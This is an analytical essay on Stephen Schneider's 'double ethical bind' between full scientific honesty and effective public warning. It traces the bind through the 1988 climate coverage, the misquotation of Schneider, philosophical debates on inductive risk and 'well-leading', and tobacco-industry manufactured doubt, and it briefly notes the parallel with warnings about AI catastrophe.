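# The double ethical bind: honest caveats and effective warnings, from climate science to AI risk

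## Schneider's dilemma between telling the whole truth and being heard

In 1988, the American climate scientist Stephen Schneider (1945–2010) used the name "double ethical bind" for a conflict between two duties scientists may have to the public. They owe an honest account of the evidence with every caveat, meaning every limit or doubt about a claim. If the evidence points to danger, they may also owe a warning that people will notice. The duties conflict because news bulletins and other channels that reach most people leave little time for hedging, which is wording a claim so that its uncertainty shows. A scientist who insists on hedging may not get on the air at all.

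People who warn of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale, face the same choice. No one has observed such a catastrophe and experts disagree about how likely it is, so stating all the doubts can sound like giving a reason to do nothing. A warning is easier to take in without the doubts, but the speaker loses credibility if the danger turns out to be smaller or later than implied.

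Schneider trained as an engineer and plasma physicist, joined the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado in 1972, and founded the journal *Climatic Change*, which first appeared in 1977. His research twice overturned or softened a striking result. In *Stephen Schneider*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Santer and Ehrlich (2014) recount how he and Ishtiaque Rasool suggested in 1971 that cooling by aerosols (fine particles in the air) could outweigh the warming from greenhouse gases. A few years later he published what was wrong with that idea, and he remained proud of doing so. In the 1980s his group re-examined "nuclear winter", the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause after a nuclear war. Early estimates put the drop at 25–30°C over land, but his group's fuller models gave 5–15°C in summer. Ehrlich was a friend and collaborator, so the memoir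 is not an impartial account of Schneider's character, but the revisions are on the scientific record.

### The summer of 1988

In the summer of 1988, much of the United States suffered extreme heat and drought. On 23 June James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a Senate committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time in the instrumental record, that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with a high degree of confidence, and that in his simulations the effect was already large enough to begin changing the odds of heat waves. He did not blame the drought on the greenhouse effect, and the Associated Press dispatch reprinted as *AP Was There* (2018) reported this in its first sentence. By September the Los Angeles Times, in *'Greenhouse Effect'* (1988), was reporting that he had told Congress the greenhouse effect might have a link to the drought. Hansen recalls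 in *1988* (2021), a draft chapter of a memoir, that most newspaper and television stories went further and reported that he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect outright.

Uncertainty, which is what the evidence leaves open, is easy to confuse with disagreement, which is a difference between people's conclusions. The witnesses at the hearing agreed that no one could attribute a particular drought to the greenhouse effect, so they shared that uncertainty. But scientists disagreed about whether anyone had yet detected human-made warming. On the morning of the hearing, Rasool, Schneider's co-author of 1971 and by then a chief scientist at NASA, told a meeting that "no respectable scientist" would say it had been detected. That afternoon, Hansen said he was 99 percent confident that the warming was a real trend and not a chance fluctuation.

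Schneider thought that news reporting tends to present uncertainty as disagreement. In *Keeping Out of the Box*, an essay on the website of CISAC, a Stanford research centre, he described how reporters who have learned to "get both sides" fit a scientist into one of two stories, either "you're worried" or "it will all be okay". Scientific opinion seldom divides that way. It may cover a spectrum, or most experts may agree while a few dissent. A scientist who describes a range of outcomes to a reporter can therefore be presented as one side of a dispute.

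### The editorial in *Climatic Change*

Schneider set out the bind later that year in his own journal. *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (Schneider, 1988) begins with the news coverage. He had argued for years that greenhouse gases could bring significant, probably unprecedented climatic change by the middle of the twenty-first century. He was somewhat pleased to see the idea reach the public, but the way it got there bothered him. Television explained the greenhouse effect with a ten-second graphic of yellow and red arrows, and the link between the drought and global warming gained credibility "simply from its repeated assertion". Yet the immediate cause of the drought in May and June was a shift in the jet stream, which sent storms into Canada. If the next summer was cold and wet, which he considered quite possible, scientists could lose public interest and some of their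 credibility.

Schneider argued that most scientists feel loyal to a method of testing ideas and watching for false ones, so they fill their public comments with caveats. Most also want to make the world a better place, which for Schneider included limiting the harm from rapid climatic change. Acting on that wish means promoting their own view of the world, and he thought scientists who do this must first openly admit their values and then put effort into promoting them. However, a twenty-second national television spot, which might reach 50 million Americans, does "not afford time for hedged statements". Scientists therefore have to look for a balance between being effective and being honest, and Schneider said he had no formula for finding it. He also rejected silence, because scientists who decline to speak leave the job to others, who may describe the science badly.

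Honesty and effectiveness don't always conflict, because an overstated warning that works this year may backfire next year if the summer is cold. Caveats are partly a way to preserve the ability to warn again. The dilemma is hardest for someone who thinks the audience will listen only once.

Hansen faced the bind after his testimony, when he held back a correction partly to protect the testimony's effect. Jerry Namias, a highly respected weather forecaster, was angry about its remarks on how ocean temperatures might have affected the atmosphere over the Midwest and Southeast. A colleague asked Hansen for a written clarification to read at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences. Hansen thought Namias was partly right, because his own model could not support a reliable analysis of one region, but he refused. He rejected Namias's view that the drought had no connection with the greenhouse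 effect, and he also feared that attention to "even a minor flaw" might reach the news and spoil whatever good the testimony had done.

### Loaded dice

Schneider's example of a statement both short and honest was the metaphor of nature's "climatic dice". He asked people to picture a region's summer as a throw of these dice, with perhaps 120 faces, some warm and some cold, some wet and some dry. A long record of past weather gives the odds of each face, as long as the causes of weather stay the same. Greenhouse gases change those causes, and he expected them to replace some of the cold faces with warm ones.

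The editorial has no figures for how many faces are of each kind, so this split is an illustration, not Schneider's. Suppose 40 faces are cold, 40 normal and 40 hot, and warming turns 20 of the cold faces hot.

| | Cold | Normal | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original die | 40 faces (1/3) | 40 faces (1/3) | 40 faces (1/3) |
| Loaded die | 20 faces (1/6) | 40 faces (1/3) | 60 faces (1/2) |

Loading the die raises the chance of a hot summer from 1/3 to 1/2, so a farmer should now expect about five hot summers in a decade instead of about three. But one hot summer is weak evidence that the die is loaded, because the loaded die produces hot summers only 1.5 times as often as the original. Someone who began with even odds between the two dice should, after one hot summer, put the probability of loading at (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3), or 60 percent. A cold summer would not refute the loading either, because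 the loaded die still produces one about every six years. If the same observer saw a cold summer first, they should lower the probability of loading from one half to one third. These numbers illustrate Schneider's worry about 1989, that a cold year would be compatible with everything he believed but the public might well take it as proof that he was wrong.

On these figures, an observer who watched only this region's summers would need more than thirty of them, on average, before the evidence favoured the loaded die by twenty to one, assuming that summers are independent of one another. Warming can be detected sooner in worldwide averages because much of the local variation cancels out. Hansen's 99 percent confidence rested on a global rise of 0.4°C in two decades, about three times the usual year-to-year fluctuation. Schneider concluded that people who wait for more data must then adapt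 to a larger dose of climatic change. He wrote that whether to act on present evidence or resolve more of the uncertainty first was a value judgement either way, not a testable hypothesis.

The loaded-dice metaphor conveys urgency because loading the dice changes the odds of every later throw, and it conveys doubt because anyone who has played dice knows that one throw proves nothing. An editor can cut an ordinary caveat because it is a separate sentence, but even the short statement that someone has loaded the dice keeps most of the doubt. Hansen had the same idea and took real dice onto a Sunday television programme three days after his testimony. One die represented the climate of 1951–1980 and had two red sides for hot summers, two white and two blue. The other represented the end of the century and had four red sides. He put the chance of a hot summer in the late 1980s at 40–60 percent,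 up from 33 percent in 1951–1980.

The dice metaphor conveys the role of chance accurately, but it suggests that the odds were better known than they were. A gambler can count the faces of a die, while climate scientists in 1988 had to estimate from imperfect models how many faces had changed.

### The *Discover* interview and Simon's quotation

In October 1989 the magazine *Discover* published an interview in which Schneider put the bind more bluntly. As scientists, he said, "we must include all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But scientists are also human beings who want a better world, he said, and here that meant reducing the risk of disastrous climatic change. To do that they needed broad public support, which required a great deal of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, and make simplified, dramatic statements that hardly mention any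 doubts. He said that no formula could solve the bind and that each scientist had to decide on the right balance between effectiveness and honesty. He added, "I hope that means being both."

The editorial includes a duty to declare one's values, which is absent from the 1989 interview passage. The passage adds the scary scenarios and the closing hope.

The passage became notorious through shortened versions and one falsified version, which came from Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland who held that almost every measure of human welfare was improving. In *Resources and Population* (1996), an article for the American Physical Society's newsletter, *APS News*, Simon wrote that he did not criticize people for mistaken warnings unless they were wilfully ignorant or dishonest, but that some forecasts were "knowingly exaggerated or false". As evidence, he quoted Schneider as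 advising that scientists "should consider stretching the truth" to win support. Schneider never said this; the words replaced his phrase "To do that we need". Simon also left out the opening on the duty to include all doubts, the phrase "double ethical bind" and the final sentence.

That August, *APS News* published a reply in which Schneider (1996) reprinted the whole passage with the invented words in brackets. By his account, Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue was printed but kept defending a shortened version as the correct quotation. Schneider said he had already explained the context to Simon months earlier, during a debate on Australian television.

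The shortened quotation kept circulating. John Q (2005), in *Google and the quote doctors*, traced one instance from the sociologist Frank Furedi to a *Guardian* article by Dick Taverne, and guessed that it had come from the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg via *The Economist*, though Lomborg had printed the full text in a footnote. Simon's invented wording also reappeared, in a 2014 legal brief reproduced in a comparison hosted by DeSmog, a website hostile to climate skeptics. The brief has "should consider stretching the truth" in the middle of the passage and omits the last sentence. It cites Schneider's correction as its source but leaves out the brackets that marked the words as false.

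### Whether the full passage licenses exaggeration

*The Schneider Quote* (2009) traces the cuts in Schneider's statement to an editorial in the *Detroit News* and sets the cut and full texts side by side. The blogger had seen the cut version in a YouTube comment and written to ask Schneider where it came from, and Schneider called it "a major misquote". Several readers replied that the full text was hardly better. They argued that balancing honesty against effectiveness means giving up some of one for the other, that letting each scientist decide how much permits each to be less than fully honest, and that a hope of being both is weaker than a rule. A forensic scientist who commented on the post by John Q compared the passage with his own work, in which he brings out the limits of his results on the witness stand without waiting for cross-examination. He wanted Schneider to have said that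 scientists feel the temptation and must resist it.

The editorial gives this reading some support. In it, Schneider wrote of "uneasy trade-offs among worthy but conflicting values" and included honesty among those values. He also asked for metaphors that do not do "too much damage" to complex knowledge, which allows for a little damage.

Other parts of the texts count against it. In the interview, honesty means including *all* the doubts, which no twenty-second statement can do. Schneider likewise explained in 1996 that "being honest" meant covering all the caveats in depth. On this reading, a scientist who speaks briefly has to leave out some caveats. An astronomer in the same discussion gave an example. In his journal papers he writes that either some new measurements of the Sun's composition are wrong or physicists need new physics to explain its interior. He would simply tell a reporter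 that the measurements are wrong, because that is what he believes. He leaves out an alternative but asserts nothing he thinks false. The editorial was also a response to the coverage of 1988, which exaggerated in the direction that favoured Schneider's cause, and he complained about it.

Lack of time explains missing caveats, but the phrase about scary scenarios is harder to explain that way. A reassuring scenario takes no longer to describe than a frightening one, so a scientist who chooses the frightening one does so for its effect. Schneider later said that "being effective" meant presenting all the plausible threats, which is milder than what he told *Discover*, where it meant winning coverage and support. Nothing in these texts permits scientists to say false things, and Simon's version was a fabrication in substance as well as in wording. But Schneider did accept leaving doubts out,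 and the only limit he set was the individual scientist's conscience.

The climate scientist Judith Curry is a critic of how her field presents its consensus. On the first anniversary of Schneider's death, she argued in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change* that the bind arises only for scientists who try to influence the public and policy, not for those who tell the media about a new finding. She is right about how Schneider described it, since one side of the bind is the wish to improve the world. But in 1988 reporters were calling scientists who had no new finding to announce and asking them whether the greenhouse effect had caused the drought. Even a scientist with no policy views would have had to choose what to leave out of the answer.

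### Schneider's remedies

Schneider complained that people who quoted the interview against him also left out his solutions. One was to use metaphors that succinctly convey both urgency and uncertainty, such as the dice. Another was to write at several lengths, from short editorials to articles to books, so that anyone who heard the brief version could look up the caveats and risks in more detail.

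He also wanted scientists to keep three questions apart when they spoke in public. "What can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions. "What to do" is a choice about values, which he told *The New Republic* should be "values informed by science", in an interview excerpted in *Stephen Schneider* (2009). He added that scientists who give odds should make clear which are objective and which are subjective. An objective probability rests on something like a long run of throws. A subjective one is an expert's judgement about a system whose parts interact in ways no one has fully measured, and most of the important odds in climate science are subjective. The distinction partly makes up for the weakness of the dice metaphor. Schneider also brought it into official practice when he and Richard Moss wrote guidance for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations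 body that assesses climate research, on how its authors should express their confidence in a finding. According to Santer and Ehrlich, colleagues called the pair the "uncertainty cops".

Curry fully agreed with having a range of writings and saw no problem with scientists stating how certain they were. She objected to their reliance on metaphors, which she thought was meant more to win political support than to help people understand. She also thought that scientists who relied on metaphors were taking the limits of the mass media for granted, when by then they could write at any length on blogs.

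A few weeks before he died in July 2010, Schneider tried his remedies on 52 self-described doubters of climate change on the Australian television programme *Insight*. In an exchange that Curry reprints, one man said he would like to hear climate scientists "admit some doubt". Schneider replied that he had been doing so for forty years and told the man to read his book. The answer was fair, but it exposed the weak point of the hierarchy of writings, which helps only people who go looking. He did better at separating odds from values. He said it would be irresponsible to leave out either the better cases or the worst ones, because a scientist's job is to report the risk. He then said that he would not take a 10 percent risk with the planet's life-support system, and labelled this a personal value. He also granted that some scientists overstate. *Climate Scientist Stephen Schneider Versus The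 Sceptics* (2014), a case study of the programme, records that few hands went up when the moderator asked towards the end whether he had changed any minds. One of the doubters did pick up his complaint about soundbite journalism and agree with it.

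## Ethical arguments about what a scientist may leave out

Any short statement about a risk leaves something out, but some omissions are worse than others. Suppose a group of glaciologists concludes that an ice sheet has about a 5 percent chance of starting to collapse this century. They based the figure on expert judgement because their models represent the ice poorly. One of them has a few seconds on the evening news and could describe the finding in any of four ways.

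| | What the scientist says | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | "The ice sheet will start to collapse this century." | The scientist asserts something they think is probably false. |
| Misleading by omission | "Our research shows that the ice sheet could start to collapse this century." | The sentence is true, but listeners may well think collapse is likely. |
| Simplifying | "There is about a one in twenty chance that the ice sheet will start to collapse this century." | Listeners learn the odds but not how the scientists arrived at them. |
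| Adding a labelled personal judgement | "There is about a one in twenty chance that the ice sheet will start to collapse this century. Speaking for myself, I think that is too big a risk to take." | Listeners can reject the scientist's view of the risk and still accept the odds. |

A misleading speaker may leave the audience with the same false belief as a liar would, that collapse is likely. The misleading speaker can later point out that every word was true, but this protects only the speaker. The simplified sentence is open to a milder objection, because some listeners will mistake the one in twenty for a measurement. A careful speaker would therefore add "in our judgement", in line with Schneider's advice to label subjective odds.

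Whether an omission misleads depends on how listeners interpret the words, which speakers can easily misjudge. In *Communicating Uncertainty* (2012), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalled an American intelligence estimate of 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, asked the other members what probability they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. If the people who approved a phrase disagree this much about its meaning, listeners have little hope of working out the probability from "could" or "may".

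If a speaker doesn't state the odds, listeners may also infer the wrong ones from how alarmed the speaker seems. In October 2005 Fischhoff and his colleagues asked two groups how likely H5N1 avian flu was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts said around 10 percent, but the technology experts gave higher figures. Fischhoff thought the technology experts had probably seen how worried the health experts were and assumed a high probability. The worry was reasonable even at 10 percent, because 15 percent of cases were expected to be fatal.

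### The argument from inductive risk

The glaciologists also have to decide whether a 5 percent chance is worth a warning. Such decisions involve what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid ethical values in these decisions because evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

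Ordinary statistics involves the same choice. A researcher who tests at the 5 percent significance level accepts that when no effect exists, the test will still report one about 5 percent of the time. That level is a convention, and Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about it. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough to set it off.

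Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the argument, that scientists should report a probability and leave each user to weigh the consequences of error. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus may be good enough for inoculating a monkey but not for inoculating a child. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will therefore serve either the vet or the physician badly.

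Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so still has to make a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, though he considered the objection one of the most serious to his view. He also admitted that his account looked little like science as people know it, since books on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them probabilities.

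Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, renews the defence of Jeffrey's reply, while Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. For public warnings, Jeffrey has the better case. A factory inspector knows what the belt buckles are for, and an adviser can ask the minister what is at stake, but a broadcast reaches the physician and the vet at the same time, and they have different things at stake. Stephen John reaches a similar view by a different argument in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), which treats inductive risk as an argument about what scientists ought to communicate and holds that it does not apply when they address the public.

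Heather Douglas, who did much to revive Rudner's argument, pointed out that scientists face such choices long before they announce a result. Researchers who study whether dioxins cause cancer have to interpret ambiguous data and choose between a model with a safe threshold and one without. If they underestimate the risk, the public remains exposed to a poison, and if they overestimate it, regulators shut down useful businesses. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not stand in for evidence. On this view, scientists may ask for less proof before warning of a catastrophe than before giving reassurance, as long as they don't overstate the proof they have.

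Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replied that the argument assumes scientists must give plain answers. They can instead hedge by reporting a range, running several models, or saying what follows if one accepts a certain error rate. Douglas had objected that an estimate of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and that deciding this further doubt is unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz answered that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, or, in the extreme case, report that they do not know. He based this on the IPCC's guidance for its authors, a successor to Schneider and Moss's guidance. The IPCC guidance matches the form of a finding to one of six states of knowledge. Where experts understand a process poorly, they say so. Where they can justify only an order of magnitude, they give only that, and they give a full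 probability distribution only when the evidence supports one.

Betz is right that a safe statement always exists, but scientists have to choose among many. "We cannot rule out a collapse" and "No one has shown that a collapse will happen" may both be beyond doubt, yet they push listeners in opposite directions. Hedging also takes time. Betz's model speech for a "frank scientist" runs to about 240 words, or more than a minute and a half aloud, before the actual consequences are filled in. In a footnote he acknowledged the charge that policy makers might ignore advice this careful, which is half of Schneider's bind. He thought its proponents had given no detailed evidence for it, but that it needed investigation.

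### A threshold for warning

A simple calculation gives a first estimate of how likely a danger must be before a scientist should warn of it. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the loss from a false alarm, and L the loss from a real danger that nobody warned about. Assume for now that a warning about a real danger prevents all of L.

| | Danger is real (probability p) | No danger (probability 1 − p) |
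|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | C |
| Stay silent | L | 0 |

The expected cost of warning is (1 − p)C and the expected cost of silence is pL. Warning is the better choice when (1 − p)C < pL. Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + L), so the rule is to warn when

p > C/(C + L).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 19, the threshold for warning is a probability of 1/20, or 5 percent. At exactly that probability, a hundred warnings would on average include 95 false alarms, which do 95 units of harm, and 5 correct warnings, which prevent 5 × 19 = 95 units. A speaker can therefore reasonably warn of something they do not expect to happen.

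The calculation justifies warning at 5 percent, but not speaking as if the probability were 95 percent, because listeners have their own losses to weigh. Suppose a coastal family would lose 4 by moving if the sea stayed put, and 6 by staying if it rose. They should move only if the probability of a rise is above 4/(4 + 6), or 40 percent. If they hear the true figure of 5 percent, they will stay. If they hear 95 percent, they will move, against their own interests. The scientist who inflated the figure has made Jeffrey's mistake on purpose, by settling a decision that belonged to the family.

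The formula also leaves out the effect of one warning on later ones. Suppose that every false alarm carries a 10 percent chance of making people ignore a later warning that would have prevented another loss of 19. That adds 1.9 to the expected loss from a false alarm, and the threshold rises to 2.9/(2.9 + 19), or about 13 percent. Exaggeration is likely to make this worse. Fischhoff noted that after the H5N1 scare, officials who had seemed to imply a 70 percent chance of a pandemic could look alarmist when none came. Someone who had clearly said 10 percent would have had little to explain.

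Very large losses create a different problem, because even a tiny probability can seem to justify acting. Jeffrey applied the same kind of arithmetic to Socrates' argument that people should search for knowledge even if they may never find it. If knowledge is worth 1,000 and wasted effort is a loss of 1, searching is rational at a probability of about one in a thousand. For a loss on the scale of human extinction, the threshold is so low that almost any imaginable danger might pass it. The decision then depends on whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion, which nobody can measure for an event without precedent.

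### Five principles and a duty to inform

Schneider left the balance between honesty and effectiveness to each scientist. Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer wanted scientists to base such judgements on principles rather than decide case by case. They proposed five in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014): honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. Some of these matter in themselves, but scientists may trade off the others, which matter only for what they achieve.

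Their example was the IPCC's Fourth Assessment. Its projections of future sea-level rise were incomplete because scientists were too uncertain about how the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might disintegrate. This cautious omission could also have misled readers, by leading some to underestimate the danger. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall, for example, would care most about the top of the range, which is where the missing ice matters.

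Fischhoff put more weight on what experts owe the people who rely on them, which he called a duty to inform. He argued that experts' knowledge has little practical value unless its users know how sound it is. He went through the reasons experts give for holding back their uncertainty and found most of them weak. Some think a number would suggest more precision than they have, but without one the listener has to guess. Others doubt that the public can understand probabilities, but people have a good feel for a 70 percent chance of rain, though they are often unsure whether it refers to the share of the day, the share of the area, or the chance of any measurable rain.

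He took one reason more seriously, experts' fear of being punished for candour. He thought this fear could be realistic, and he asked decision makers to protect advisers who admit doubt. He also said experts should try a message on a few people outside the field and ask them to repeat it in their own words. The glaciologist could do this before going on air to find out whether "could start to collapse" simplifies without misleading.

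### Whether openness can mislead

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), John made the most direct case against a general duty of openness, denying that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He starts from two assumptions people make when they learn from experts. The first is that scientific institutions are working properly, so that what scientists announce has met scientific standards. The second is that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. Many climate skeptics accept the second assumption and doubt the first. John argues that people judge whether the institutions work by a false picture of science. For example, they may think that a good scientist never clings to a theory, when a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until the evidence arrives.

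Someone with this false picture may see normal science and conclude that it is corrupt. John's example was "Climategate", in which a cache of climate scientists' emails became public shortly before an international climate summit in 2009. One writer asked why he should share data with someone whose aim was "to try and find something wrong with it", and another email mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore (2018) writes in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that closer inspection showed nothing like fraud. But *Climategate* (2013) cites an American poll taken six weeks after the emails came out, in which just over half of respondents had followed the story. Of these, 47 percent said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, and slightly more said they trusted climate scientists less. The poll relied on people's own accounts of how the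 news had changed their minds, and some may already have been doubters.

John therefore allowed scientists to "well-lead", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. In his view, they may hide uncertainties or give a falsely precise figure if this leads listeners to a belief that the evidence supports. He compared them to a shepherd who cries that "a pack of wolves" is attacking when there is only one, because the villagers would ignore a single wolf. The false cry gives the villagers the true belief that the sheep are in danger.

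His premise has support in Kovaka's (2019) *Climate change denial and beliefs about science*, which argued that some Americans who reject human-caused climate change consider themselves on the side of science and have serious misconceptions about what inquiry should look like. *Lying increases trust in science* reaches a similarly awkward result, that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. Its proposed remedy, however, is to teach people that science is fallible, so that bad news no longer shocks them.

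Moore objected that well-leading works only if the audience does not know about it and already trusts the speaker. Climate scientists often face the opposite situation. He compared John's view to the paternalism of American doctors in 1961, when 90 percent of those in one survey said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. He also thought John had overlooked how people judge experts in practice. Most rely on journalists, elected representatives or campaign groups to investigate for them, and few read the emails and assess the science themselves. Distrust can also prompt the scrutiny that makes institutions more trustworthy. AIDS activists, for example, challenged the way researchers ran clinical trials but did not reject medical science.

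John forbids "wishful speaking", or asserting claims that are not well established for some purpose other than informing people, because it treats listeners' beliefs as tools. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, answers that the shepherd treats them as tools too. She also doubts that a false picture of science explains much of the distrust. Scientists now compete with many other sources for people's attention and deference, and openness is a way to earn that deference back. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's paternalism.

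John's diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy. Climategate shows that a glimpse of normal scientific work can damage trust, but the scientists had not chosen to be open. Several of the emails were about keeping material from critics, which made their release more damaging. Even John's rules do little to justify exaggerating a danger to win votes for a policy, since that is wishful speaking. They allow a falsely precise figure for a well-established danger, but not a scary scenario that scientists have yet to establish.

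### Advice, advocacy and precaution

A scientist who adds a personal judgement has started to recommend something, even if the judgement is clearly labelled as personal. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes advisers, who set out the choices open to policy makers, from advocates, who argue for one of them. Reviewing books by Hansen and Schneider in *Nature* in 2010, he accused both men of mixing political advocacy with objective science. Betz (2010), in *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?*, conceded that no policy follows from facts alone, but argued that facts can support a policy once someone adds a value. For example, the finding that a substance is highly toxic is a strong reason not to eat it, because everyone agrees that dying is bad. Betz argued that Hansen and Schneider assumed most citizens would want to prevent famine and extreme weather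 at a reasonable cost, and were telling those citizens what their behaviour would lead to.

The assumption is less safe for climate change than for poison. Betz himself noted that people differ in how much they care about distant suffering and in how they treat unlikely outcomes, and a 5 percent chance of disaster next century involves both. Pielke's complaint therefore applies to a scientist who leaves the value unstated, but much less to one who says, "Speaking for myself". Scientists can also keep the roles apart without being indifferent. RealClimate's *Science is not value free* (2024) suggests that a doctor working on a vaccine should want it to work. Climate scientists seem to accept much of Pielke's standard. The IPCC authors Gundersen interviewed for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* regard freedom from values as an ideal, in public debate as well as in official advice.

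Separating odds from values doesn't settle what a government should do when nobody can state the odds. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst risk is smallest. Jeffrey considered this far too cautious as a general rule, because it amounts to assuming that nature is out to get us. He accepted that it was right in some conditions but said no one had yet explained which ones. A precautionary policy needs that explanation. It also needs a rule for dividing the burden of proof between the people who want to keep emitting and those who want them to stop.

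Schneider did much to advance the case for acting before all the evidence is in, but his framing may fall short because the double ethical bind concerns how scientists should word a warning and leaves the decision to everyone else's values. A government could hear a perfectly balanced warning and still choose to wait. Lawrence (2020), in *Why Isn’t Everybody Panicking?*, went further than Schneider and suggested that caution can be a vice in a scientist. By ordinary standards, scientists can conclusively prove a climatic harm only once it has begun and is too late to prevent. That is a good reason to describe the worst cases early, but not to leave out how likely they are.

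### Whether the duties really conflict

Schneider blamed the bind largely on short media formats. If the glaciologist had an hour to speak instead of a few seconds, there would be time for every caveat, and that part of the problem would disappear. It was perhaps smaller than Schneider made it sound, because nobody can have a duty to fit every doubt into twenty seconds. When time is short, the scientist's duty is to avoid misleading the audience. In the ice-sheet example, the honest sentence has eighteen words and the lie has nine, so being honest takes only a few more seconds.

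If saying "one in twenty" wins less support than a flat prediction, which is a question for experiments, then honesty and influence would conflict as much in an hour as in twenty seconds. This would be a conflict of duties only if scientists had a duty to win support. On Schneider's later, milder account, being effective only means presenting the plausible threats, and a scientist can do that and give the odds without deceiving anyone. People who hear the odds may legitimately decide to accept the risk and withhold their support.

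John's shepherd is the strongest counterexample. If the villagers will come for a pack of wolves but not for one wolf, a shepherd who truthfully reports one wolf will lose his sheep. His duties to be honest and to warn effectively do conflict, but only because he knows that the truth won't bring the villagers and that they would want to come if they understood. He must also be able to do without their trust next time. Scientists who warn about slow or uncertain dangers are seldom in that position, because they speak to the same public for decades and opponents check what they say.

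Short formats explain why caveats are left out, but not why scientists are tempted to exaggerate. Fischhoff insisted on candour, but he also warned that expert knowledge can do harm if it is "so hesitant that other, overstated claims push it aside". The pressure to exaggerate comes from competition for the audience's belief. Longer programmes do not remove it, because the people making overstated claims also get more time.

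## How industry documents turned admitted uncertainty into a case for delay

Scientists who warn of a danger often have opponents who profit from the activity that causes it. These opponents can quote an honest caveat accurately and then suggest that nobody knows enough to act. Manufactured doubt is an organized effort to delay action by making a risk look less settled than the evidence warrants. Court cases and leaks have made public many of the documents in which companies and their consultants planned such efforts.

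### Tobacco companies and the "body of fact"

In 1969 someone at the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson proposed using the company's advertisements to answer "the anti-cigarette forces". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes the central passage but identifies the author only tentatively. "Doubt is our product", the author wrote, calling it the best way to compete with the "body of fact" about smoking and disease already in the public's mind. The author argued that doubt would also establish a controversy, giving the company an opening to present "the real facts".

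In July 1963 the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, summarized the Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking and assessed how much it might hurt the industry. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats this as evidence that top executives knew of the dangers by the early 1960s.

In a 1972 memorandum quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the industry's Tobacco Institute, told the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed "a holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The industry had also encouraged research as the only way to settle the question. A company can follow this strategy without ever saying anything false, because it misleads by omission. The glaciologist who says only that an ice sheet "could" collapse does the same, but the company's omission reassures people.

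*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces the strategy to December 1953, when the heads of the big American tobacco companies met in New York and turned to a public relations firm for help. It follows a few physicists who became prominent during the Cold War and later disputed the evidence on several environmental and health risks. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute research money and co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which later challenged climate science. S. Fred Singer disputed the evidence on ozone depletion, second-hand smoke and global warming. Oreskes and Conway thought these men acted less for money than from a conviction that environmental regulation threatened economic freedom. If so, they may have believed much of what they said, but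 exaggerated doubt helps a company just as much when the expert is sincere.

Most of the Brown & Williamson papers became public because Merrell Williams, who worked for one of the company's law firms, took them. Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, received a set from an anonymous sender called "Mr. Butts". *JAMA*, the American medical journal, published a series on the papers, introduced by *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which also drew on material from Congress and from a former officer of British American Tobacco. Someone who smuggles papers out of a law firm is likely to take the incriminating ones, so the papers are good evidence of what particular people wrote but weaker evidence of how the whole industry thought.

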